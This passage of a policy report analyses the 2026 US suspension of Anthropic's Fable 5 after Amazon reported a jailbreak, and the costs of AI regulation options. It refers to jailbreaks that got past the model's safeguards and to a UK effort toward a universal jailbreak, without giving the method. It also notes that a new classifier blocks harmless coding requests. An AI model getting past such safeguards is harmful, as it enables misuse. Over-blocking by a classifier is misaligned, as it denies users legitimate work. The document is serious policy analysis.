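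Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. It cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, which the Harvard Law Review calls an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners. The export rules also exempt some widely distributed software, so Anthropic might have been able to claim an exemption.

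A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights stay on servers in the United States and only the use of the model crosses the border. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", but Lawfare found the legal basis at least plausible on its face. Anthropic complied instead of waiting for a court to decide, and the government later withdrew the controls, which left the question open.

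### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. According to the US official, it wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, said the company's changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 listed American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

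In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for government tests.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft's criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs, and how easily someone else could find it. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument on 12 June, when Anthropic and the government had no common standard for what counted as serious.

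### GPT-5.6 and the process since

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first outside users on 26 June, after showing the government what the model could do. At the government's request, it limited this first release to "trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the announcement without naming OpenAI, and quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days later.

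OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it made its decision while a rival's best model was offline, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said openly at a congressional hearing in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the executive order's voluntary path, according to S&P Global (2026).

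The White House has denied that it approves or rejects releases, and the executive order creates no power to do so. But in June, Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to serve each organisation on the list, and an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In practice, officials had a say in who used the strongest models first, and companies had reason to fear an export order if they disagreed.

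Kessler told the hearing that he expected the government to write more rules for frontier releases. But the longest holds on finished models that autumn were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic held back its newest models.

### What the order cost Anthropic

There seems to be no published figure for Fable 5's sales, so any estimate has to start from Anthropic's total revenue. The company took in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day, and $17 billion in the third, or $185 million a day. In late June it was probably earning about $150 million a day, or $2.7 billion over 18 days.

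Most of that money was never at risk, because customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and the company's other models. If Fable 5 would have raised total sales by 10%, the outage cost about $0.27 billion, or roughly 2% of the quarter's revenue. At 30%, it cost about $0.8 billion. The 10% and 30% figures are guesses, and 30% would be a lot for a model in its first three weeks.

The earlier worked example, with a $20 billion model and a 26-week payback window, implies a larger loss, about $2 billion of margin over 18 days. That estimate assumes the developer earns nothing from older models in the meantime and that a rival's better model arrives on schedule. Neither assumption held in June. The public couldn't use GPT-5.6 either, and Fable 5 came back eight days before GPT-5.6 was released.

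The outage fell almost entirely in the second quarter, so it can't directly explain why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third. If anything, it raised the third-quarter growth rate by lowering the second-quarter figure. With another $0.27 billion in the second quarter, third-quarter growth would have been about 43% instead of 47%.

The order may still have done some damage after July. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, which many of its customers pay for. Axios' *Export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) describes how the threat of a shutdown gave businesses another reason to spread their spending among several developers. But the causes described earlier, including weaker models, price cuts and competition from Astra, also contributed. Customers had also complained about data retention, which Anthropic had required for Fable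 5 before the order so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this had "real costs". The available accounts don't show how much each factor mattered.

For OpenAI, 13 days is 7% of a 26-week window. The actual loss was probably smaller, since the trusted partners could use GPT-5.6 during that time. It would be smaller still if OpenAI hadn't been ready for a public launch on 26 June.

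### Did it make anyone safer?

The most specific benefit is that Amazon's technique no longer works on Fable 5, according to Anthropic. But closing this gap probably did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but a group of cybersecurity experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders ask. Anthropic gave her the report but didn't control her conclusions.

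Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. The government doesn't seem to have published that evaluation, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI rejected the first changes, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this particular gap closed.

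Officials also wanted time to better protect the government's national security systems. One told Axios on 12 June that the model had to stay locked down until this was done, which could take a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). The executive order had given agencies until 2 July to start strengthening their defences, and the controls ended two days before that. Such a delay could do real good, but the benefit is unconfirmed because there seems to be no public account of what the agencies repaired.

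The order also affected defenders, because Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and some for longer. They could presumably keep using the older Mythos Preview, since the order covered only the two new models, so this harm was probably modest too.

The most lasting benefit may be Anthropic's promise to let the government test models earlier. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, but now offered more access and more staff. Officials might have gotten much of this through the framework they were already designing, without a shutdown.

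### The government's case

Anthropic had said that the hacking skills of its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 had the same skills behind safeguards, and Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. On 11 June, a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and so had a financial interest in the model's success, told the government that the safeguards had a flaw. According to thezvi, the UK's AISI had also found a substantial jailbreak before the launch and reported progress towards a universal one, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities.

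Officials could not tell within a few hours whether Amazon had found a minor gap or the first sign of a serious failure. Waiting risked a wave of break-ins that they couldn't undo, whereas they could let sales of the model resume later. Anthropic had refused their request to pause voluntarily.

Anthropic's reply that weaker models could do the same thing only partly answers the administration's worry, which was about the abilities the safeguards were meant to restrict. The reply shows that Amazon's particular jailbreak was harmless, but the next one could still be harmful. The administration's official said other models didn't reach the level of Mythos.

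The break-even test from the previous section shows roughly what officials had to believe to justify the order. If the outage cost $0.3 billion and a large cyberattack would do $100 billion of damage, the order had to lower the chance of such an attack by 0.3 percentage points. It would do so if there was a one-in-ten chance that the safeguards were badly broken and leaving the model online in that state would have raised the chance of an attack by three points. That is a high estimate, but a reasonable official might have accepted it on the first evening. It became harder to accept as days passed and experts found nothing worse than what Amazon had reported. The case for taking Fable 5 offline for a weekend is therefore considerably stronger than the case for keeping it offline for 18 days.

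### Objections to any restriction

Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that criminals don't care whether they are allowed to export something. He would prefer the government to strengthen its own systems. This is a strong objection to a rule based on nationality but a weaker one to a shutdown, because criminals can't use a closed model that nobody is serving.

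William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls deprive American companies of the revenue they need for their next products and encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers, as happened with night-vision equipment and communications satellites. An 18-day outage is too short to cause much of this directly, but the fear of another one could. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), says in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that foreign customers must choose between American models they could lose at any moment and weaker alternatives, many of them Chinese.

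Reinsch thinks uncontrolled access to AI is dangerous as well, and he doesn't conclude that the government should leave AI alone. He also thinks nobody will find a permanent technical fix. He advises innovating faster than China, which may protect the American lead but wouldn't stop anyone from misusing the leading model.

### Objections to an unannounced one

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dean Ball, cited earlier for his argument that a delay shortens a developer's payback window, called the order "cartoonish" on the night it came out. He wrote that there are many possible ways to regulate and that the administration had "picked a very wrong point" among them. According to Herrera and Nolan, Sam Altman had not commented publicly on the dispute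 by 18 June, although his company stood to gain customers from the order and to lose if it became a precedent.

Froman complains mainly that companies cannot be certain when or how the state will intervene. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) likewise criticises the administration as volatile. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that a real security rule would apply to the whole industry. If Amazon's finding justified recalling Fable 5, it should also have justified recalling GPT-5.5.

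Kessler replied that the law didn't require other departments to review such a letter, and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A better defence is that a government that has just learned of a dangerous flaw may have to act before it can consult anyone, and that publishing its reasons could tell attackers where to look. But this justifies secrecy only about the technique, and Anthropic's researchers needed to know what to fix. Lutnick's letter gave them no explanation, so they couldn't tell whether the government wanted them to block one jailbreak, which was feasible, or every jailbreak, which Reddie and many security experts consider impossible at present.

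The way the government acted could also make companies less candid. Amazon reported a flaw in a product it partly owned, and the product became unavailable the next day. Another investor might now hesitate to tell officials about a similar flaw. Developers also have a new reason to play down what their models can do, because Anthropic's warnings about Mythos helped officials justify the order.

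## Which rules reduce misuse risk at the least cost to investment?

Rules that don't delay a model's release cost investors the least. Starting tests during training and restricting a few dangerous functions to vetted users would probably cost a developer much less than a month's delay, and the restrictions would last longer than a month. Governments still need some power to block a model in case it fails the tests. But legislators must first decide which developers a law covers, and the usual measure, training compute, is becoming a poor guide to danger.

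### Whom should the rules cover?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois adopted both tests in SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

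California earlier considered a test based on training cost. Critics of SB 1047, a 2024 bill, complained that its threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper, so its sponsors added a second condition, that the computing for the run cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that New York's law also has a $100 million test.

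*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, suggests regulating companies instead of models. The rules would cover any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level because their products change quickly. Anthropic (2026) combined the two approaches in its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

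### What the compute thresholds cost in dollars

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated in 2024 what training runs at the thresholds would cost. He assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip could perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, that a good training run would achieve 40% of that, and that a chip-hour cost $2. On those assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failures, bringing the total to about $104 million. His estimate for a run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations was $10.4 million.

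These prices are now out of date. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the estimate Scharre used, Clark's figures would be about $46 million and $4.6 million in late 2026. A less efficient developer would pay more. At the price per operation used earlier for Chinese developers, reaching the two thresholds would cost $225 million and $22.5 million.

Clark predicted that the European threshold would cover many more companies than its drafters expected, because plenty of companies could afford a ten-million-dollar run. The falling price of such a run supports his prediction. The threshold can also miss important models. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with an estimated 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after someone notices it.

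### How each trigger ages

As chips get cheaper, a compute threshold covers more companies, because more of them can afford a fixed number of operations. A cost threshold exempts larger and larger training runs. At $46 million for 10²⁶ operations, SB 1047's $100 million threshold would now allow about 2.2 × 10²⁶, and models with older capabilities would no longer be regulated once they became cheap to train. That suits a law aimed at new dangers, but an attacker may need only the older capabilities.

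A cost threshold also needs a rule for how to price a training run. GPT-4's final run cost $40 million or $800 million, depending on the method, so a developer allowed to choose the method could probably keep its next model below the threshold.

Reinforcement learning poses a different problem for compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also improve when they get more time to think about each answer, and training compute doesn't measure that improvement. A cost threshold works a little better for reinforcement learning because the method uses chips inefficiently, which makes each operation more expensive.

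Counting the operations is becoming harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law should include failed runs, synthetic data, and training that continues after release. Two states could answer differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered. Developers would also have a reason to choose a counting method that kept them below the threshold, and regulators would have to spend their time auditing the calculations.

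Distillation weakens every trigger. Suppose a follower collects 100 billion tokens from a stronger model, the most that MiniMax may have taken from Claude. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each weight in use, so even if the stronger model used a trillion weights at a time, generating them all would take only about 2 × 10²³ operations. That is 2% of the European threshold, so counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the AI Act does, would bring the follower only slightly closer to it.

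A company-size trigger holds up best when training methods change, but it misses small companies that follow the leaders. Denain and Wu found research computing budgets far below $1 billion at Z.ai and MiniMax, though the companies may spend much more now. Z.ai later released GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in AISI's hacking study. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that, on paper, the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. However, a developer below the revenue threshold has only the lighter duties.

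It therefore makes sense to use company size to decide who has year-round duties, such as security and audits, and to also test the abilities of any model whose weights a developer plans to publish. In its framework, Anthropic also expects ability-based thresholds to replace compute thresholds eventually. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that nobody yet agrees how to define or measure dangerous properties. Their objection is good for deception or loss of control, but weaker for hacking. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack would cost less than $1,000 in computing with Anthropic's Opus models, so even a small developer could afford that test once somebody had built it.

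*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, discusses a more ambitious approach in which officials would estimate the risk each company creates and cap it, for example at a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Each company could then reduce its estimated risk in whatever way was cheapest, which economists would normally welcome. But the group concedes that such estimates are subjective. Experts' forecasts of a major epidemic differed 200-fold in the survey described earlier, so whether a company complied with the cap could depend mostly on who estimated its risk.

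### What officials know before they act

Suppose a model generation costs $20 billion to develop, including $3 billion for the final run. That 15% share is within the range Denain and Wu found for research computing. The developer would have spent the other $17 billion on experiments, failed runs, data and staff before the final run began.

| When the rule acts | Already spent | What officials can know | Misuse the rule can stop |
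|---|---|---|---|
| Before investors finance a cluster | Almost nothing | Owner, size and planned security | Some theft of weights and anonymous use of chips |
| Before the final run | $17 billion | Safety plan, and results from smaller models | Misuse of a model that nobody could make safe, if officials can predict it |
| During the run | $17 to $20 billion | Abilities of unfinished versions | Little directly, but safeguards can be ready sooner |
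| Before release | $20 billion | Abilities and safeguards of the finished model | Most misuse by customers |
| After release | $20 billion, partly earned back | Real attacks and jailbreaks | Further misuse of a closed model |

If investors know about a rule before they finance a cluster, they can price it in, which avoids the hold-up problem. But a cluster serves many models over several years, and nobody can say in advance what those models will do. Early rules should therefore cover precautions that matter whatever the models do, such as protecting the weights and checking who rents the chips.

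A government can require a safety plan or a licence before the final training run. Plans cost developers little. California already requires large developers to publish one, and Illinois will do so from 2028, according to Crowell & Moring. Plans alone do little to prevent misuse, because developers write them and usually let themselves decide whether to pause. They become more useful if a regulator can punish a company for lying about them, as Anthropic proposes.

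Requiring a licence for each run could stop a dangerous model before the developer spends the last $3 billion, but officials would have to judge the model before it existed. Blocking a model that they would otherwise have to block later saves $3 billion. Blocking a harmless model that would have earned $20 billion of margin loses $17 billion, after subtracting the $3 billion not spent on the run, so one such mistake cancels the savings from nearly six correct decisions. A licence for the company, which it could lose for poor security or false reports, would avoid this problem because officials wouldn't have to make a prediction about each model.

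Testing during the run gives better information without necessarily delaying anything. If a 30-day review begins 20 days before the model is ready, it delays the release by only ten days, and the loss falls from $3.3 billion to $1.1 billion. The overlap could be longer if evaluators had access like that of employees. But Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, and developers add many safeguards near the end, so some testing of the finished model would still be necessary.

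### What the rules cost near release

Staged release means giving a model to vetted users before releasing it to the public. It costs less than a full delay because the vetted users pay. If they provide 40% of the new model's margin, a 30-day stage costs the developer $2.0 billion. Meanwhile, defenders can use the model to repair software, as some did with Mythos. The stage should end when the repairs are finished or an open-weight model has caught up.

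Access controls let the public use the model but reserve selected functions, such as writing working attacks on software, for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities this way. Suppose the controls also block some harmless work and cost 2% of the margin over the 26 weeks, or $0.4 billion. A 30-day delay would be cheaper only if the controls cost more than 16% of the margin. The controls also protect for the whole period, whereas a delay ends after a month. However, users may find jailbreaks, and the controls hardly work at all for open weights.

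A recall withdraws a model after release, when officials have evidence from actual use but some of the harm may already have happened. An 18-day recall of the model in the example costs $2.0 billion if customers have no older model to use. If the developer can switch off only the faulty function and keep 90% of sales, the cost is $0.2 billion, so a law should make officials try this narrower remedy first. Nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded, so checks on an open-weight model have to come before release.

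The following table shows each rule's cost to the developer and, in the last column, how much the rule would have to reduce the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe to justify that cost. The costs are illustrations based on the assumptions above, and they assume that rivals don't have to wait.

| Rule | Cost to the developer | Risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and yearly audit (50 staff) | $0.017 billion | 0.002 points |
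| Switching off one function for 18 days | $0.2 billion | 0.02 points |
| Access controls that lose 2% of margin | $0.4 billion | 0.04 points |
| 30-day review, 20 days of it during training | $1.1 billion | 0.11 points |
| 30-day staged release | $2.0 billion | 0.20 points |
| 30-day review after training | $3.3 billion | 0.33 points |

Even at $17 million, a safety plan is a waste of money if it changes nothing. Access controls directly limit what an attacker can get from the model, and they cost about an eighth as much as a month's delay. They look like the best value for closed models, provided that someone outside the company tests whether they work.

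### What the drug regulator's deadlines changed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked under review deadlines since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies had complained that the agency took years to decide on new drugs. Under the act, they pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the agency commits to deciding most applications on time. The target is six months for an important advance, and for an ordinary drug it was initially 12 months and later ten.

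The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to a 2002 report by Congress's auditors. The deadline wasn't the only cause, because the fees also paid for many more reviewers.

The evidence on safety is mixed. The same auditors found that about 3.5% of the drugs the FDA approved after the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, only slightly more than the 3.1% before it. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that decisions bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal of drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval was very wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, which would explain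 some of the pattern even if reviewers did not rush.

Even so, the law may have done more good than harm. Philipson and colleagues, also in 2008, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn led to the loss of at most about 56,000. A regulator that counted only the dangerous drugs it approved would have missed the larger benefit.

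The FDA has a deadline for deciding on a drug, but it can reject the drug, and the company still can't sell it if the FDA misses the date. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a time set by law. Unlike the FDA, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

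Khan (2026) calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. The mandate would protect the public least when several companies submitted models at once and CAISI was overloaded. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. A single 14-day extension would add at most $1.5 billion in the example above. That is expensive, but investors could plan for it, and the government would have a reason to give CAISI enough staff.

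Much of the FDA's experience doesn't transfer to AI. A successful drug sells for years under patent, whereas the FDA's six-month fast track would use up the AI model's entire 26-week payback window. Drug reviewers also study finished clinical trials with agreed measures of success, while Khan notes that AI evaluators still lack agreed methods even for biological and cyber abilities. A drug mostly harms the patients who take it, and doctors can often spot the problem and stop prescribing it, but one misused model could cause a disaster among people who never used it. That is a reason for stricter checks than the FDA's, and the short payback window is a reason for faster ones. Starting the tests during training is the only obvious way to make them both stricter and faster.

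### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei asked in June for an AI regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft before they carry passengers. In his November essay, he outlined a law with five parts, which Deutscher (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began a new model or wanted to use one internally. A federal agency or a licensed outside company would check the work, and auditors would stage cyberattacks to test how well developers protected their model weights. Independent evaluators would work inside each company. The government could block models that passed certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

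The remaining part is the waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a new model to build its successors. If a fifth of the model's value came from internal use, as in the earlier example, suspending all of that use would cost the developer $1.3 to $2.0 billion. That might be worth paying to keep control of AI research, but the waiting period would do little to prevent misuse, because customers could still use the model. A legislator who cares mainly about biological attacks or hacking could leave it out.

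InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further. This is the least attractive part for investors, because every state that set its own test could add another deadline, and a developer would have to wait for the slowest test or withhold the model in that state. Anthropic's more flexible June framework would let federal law override state rules on the same safety functions if the federal law was at least as strict as the framework.

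The June framework also includes options for limiting the agency's power to block a release, which matter in light of that month's private letter to Anthropic. One option would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Another would require it to seek a court order, and any emergency order would lapse after a set time unless the court upheld it. Legislators could adopt both, so that investors would know in advance what might stop a release.

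Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They propose evolving limits on how much more intelligent AI may become than people, and say developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new ability threshold. To measure progress, they favour perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower score is better.

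Perplexity doesn't depend on what the developer spent, so it would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold missed. But two models could predict ordinary text equally well even if only one could break into a hospital's network, and extra training in hacking might hardly change the score. Regulators could use perplexity to help choose which models need closer testing, but they shouldn't rely on it to judge which are safe to release. The essay also says the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor the model, which mainly protects against loss of control.

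The two companies' positions are closer than they were in June, when OpenAI wanted an evaluator that couldn't block anything. But Altman and Brockman don't say who would judge the safeguards or what would happen to a developer that failed, which makes their plan harder to support or criticize than Amodei's.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposal met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". President Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American progress and help China catch up. That worry is reasonable for a delay by the United States alone, which would shorten the American lead, but much less so for security tests that make it harder for China to steal model weights.

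### Would such rules protect the leaders from competition?

Another objection is that rules written by leading developers will entrench them. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and test laboratories over billions of dollars of sales, far more than a small company has. Leading companies also tend to propose rules that require what they already do, so complying costs them less than it costs a newcomer.

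There seem to be no published accounts of what a frontier developer spends on compliance, but a rough estimate shows how much heavier the burden would be for smaller companies. Fifty full-time staff at $330,000 each, the pay figure that Cottier and colleagues used, would cost $16.5 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of a $20 billion development cost. For a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, it is 3.3% of revenue, a significant but survivable expense. For a start-up whose only other expense was a $4.6 million training run of 10²⁵ operations, compliance would cost more than three times as much as the run.

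The revenue tests in the state laws are meant to spare that start-up. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions free them from heavier compliance burdens. Khan compares audits and evaluations to "a tollbooth at the moment a startup tries to cross into the frontier tier". Illinois's law eases that transition slightly. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by Morrison Foerster, says that yearly independent audits begin in 2028 and that a company that qualifies as a large developer after that has 90 days before it must hire an auditor. Duties that increased with revenue would ease the transition further.

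Rules that delay a release favour incumbents more than rules that require paperwork do. A 30-day review takes a much larger share of the margin from a model that stays competitive for a few weeks than from one that sells for a year. A newcomer with a weak brand and a small sales force probably has less time to sell its model, so it could suffer most even if the same rule applies to every developer. Staged release similarly favours some customers, because companies on the trusted list can use the best model before their competitors can.

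Self-interest doesn't fully explain Anthropic's proposals. Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period at least four times as long as the 14 days his company is trying, and a power to block models would apply to Anthropic's before most others. A cynic could answer that a company that is ahead gains from slowing everyone down. Congress doesn't need to determine his motives, because it can adopt the security and testing rules and set the thresholds without the companies' help.

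Competition and safety conflict most over open-weight models, which put pressure on the leading developers' prices but can't be controlled through access restrictions or recall. If a government required developers to show that an open-weight model couldn't seriously help an attacker, it would prevent some misuse that no other rule can prevent, but it would also protect Anthropic and OpenAI from some of their cheapest competitors. Testing only for a few severe abilities and publishing the standard in advance would reduce that protection but not remove it.

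## Who should pay for security, testing and catastrophic losses?

Leading developers can afford to protect and test their own models. Public money is better spent on things no single company has reason to provide, such as tests of foreign models and help against hostile states. No developer or insurer could cover a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so most of the loss would fall on victims and taxpayers under any realistic scheme. The governments that have to divide these costs have their own interests, because they want both the investment and the models.

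### What governments stand to lose

Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, estimated in February that the hyperscalers would spend about $646 billion on capital projects in 2026, or 2% of US GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Several of the companies have since raised their spending plans. Epoch AI's worldwide figure of nearly $1 trillion equals 3% of US GDP, though some of that money goes to sites outside the United States.

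Politicians notice this spending in the growth figures. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years. When the first, lower estimate came out, President Trump told reporters the country was doing "unbelievably well" (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

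AI contributes less to US growth than the investment figures suggest, because much of the equipment is imported. Statisticians subtract imports from GDP because they have already counted the same equipment as investment, so buying a foreign chip leaves GDP roughly unchanged. Kommersant is therefore misleading when it concludes that AI is holding the economy back, based on analysts' calculation that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that the investment added and the imports subtracted were about equal in the third quarter, but the calculation doesn't separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses more American labour. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) gives a much larger share for AI. Federal Reserve economists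 quoted in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) say the share is hard to measure because the national accounts have no separate line for AI.

Delaying one model would hardly affect any of these numbers. The 30-day delay in the earlier example costs the developer $3.3 billion, about 0.01% of US GDP. A rule that made the hyperscalers cut their investment by a tenth would remove about $65 billion of spending, or 0.2% of GDP, though lower imports would offset much of the effect on GDP. The political consequences could still be serious, because voters also notice falling share prices and cancelled building projects. Daily Sabah's *World leaders weigh on AI's role as driver of growth, its risks* reports that the International Monetary Fund projects a decline in AI investment could lower global GDP by 0.4% by 2028. But the fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, also warned that without safeguards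 "the risks may exceed the opportunities".

So far, governments are mostly protecting benefits they expect later. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effects on overall productivity still appear small.

Governments also depend on a few companies for the models themselves. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a calculation that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers computing power and data. The ratio exaggerates the gap, because this is one small programme and the private figure covers far more than research. It is fairer to compare private spending with federal spending on AI research outside defence. A national commission recommended $32 billion a year by 2026, but the government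 spends about a tenth of that, and Anthropic spent three times the government's annual amount on computing in a single quarter.

This dependence weakens a government's threats, since the June order against Mythos 5 also cut off federal agencies.

### Who loses when someone steals the weights?

The weights of a model that cost billions to develop fit on an ordinary hard drive, since a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte. Once a thief has copied the weights, the developer can't cut off the thief's access to them.

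If a hostile state steals a model, the developer bears only part of the damage. The state probably wouldn't sell the model openly in the United States, so the developer would keep most of its American customers. But the state could use the model to attack power grids or to help its own companies catch up, and other people would bear those losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the developer $3 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that better security would lower the chance of a theft from 30% to 10%. The improvement is worth $0.6 billion to the developer and $4.6 billion to society as a whole. If it costs $1 billion, the developer won't buy it, even though the benefit to society would be more than four times the cost.

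In 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told the US government that the lack of security was "a clear market failure" and that companies which spent enough to keep out China's best hackers risked falling behind their rivals.

RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights. SL-1 protects against amateurs, SL-2 against professional hackers making a modest effort, and SL-3 against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. SL-4 protects against routine attacks by the most capable states, and SL-5 against the operations those states care about most. According to IFP, no AI training data centre had reached SL-4 in early 2025. IFP reported in 2026 that well-resourced, state-backed groups can still steal weights.

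According to IFP, RAND estimates that a secure data centre would cost $37 to $50 million as a pilot and $277 to $345 million at the scale of a large business. These facilities are for running models and are far smaller than training sites. Epoch AI's price for a one-gigawatt site is more than a hundred times RAND's highest figure, and nobody seems to have published the cost of bringing a site that large up to SL-5.

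The slowdown from strict security may cost more than building it. Fewer people can access the weights, code goes through more checks and experiments take longer. IFP gives no figure for this cost, and there seems to be no public estimate. Anthropic postponed pre-training by six weeks, partly to protect its weights, which gives a rough idea. In the example of a $20 billion model with a 26-week payback window, losing six weeks of sales costs $4.6 billion, 13 times RAND's highest estimate, though security would account for only part of that.

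A grant for locks and guards doesn't make up for the six weeks a developer loses. Requiring the same security from every leading American developer would help more, because none would then fall far behind the others. Chinese developers would not slow down, but they would find it harder to steal an American model, and one theft could erase the whole American lead.

### Should taxpayers subsidise security?

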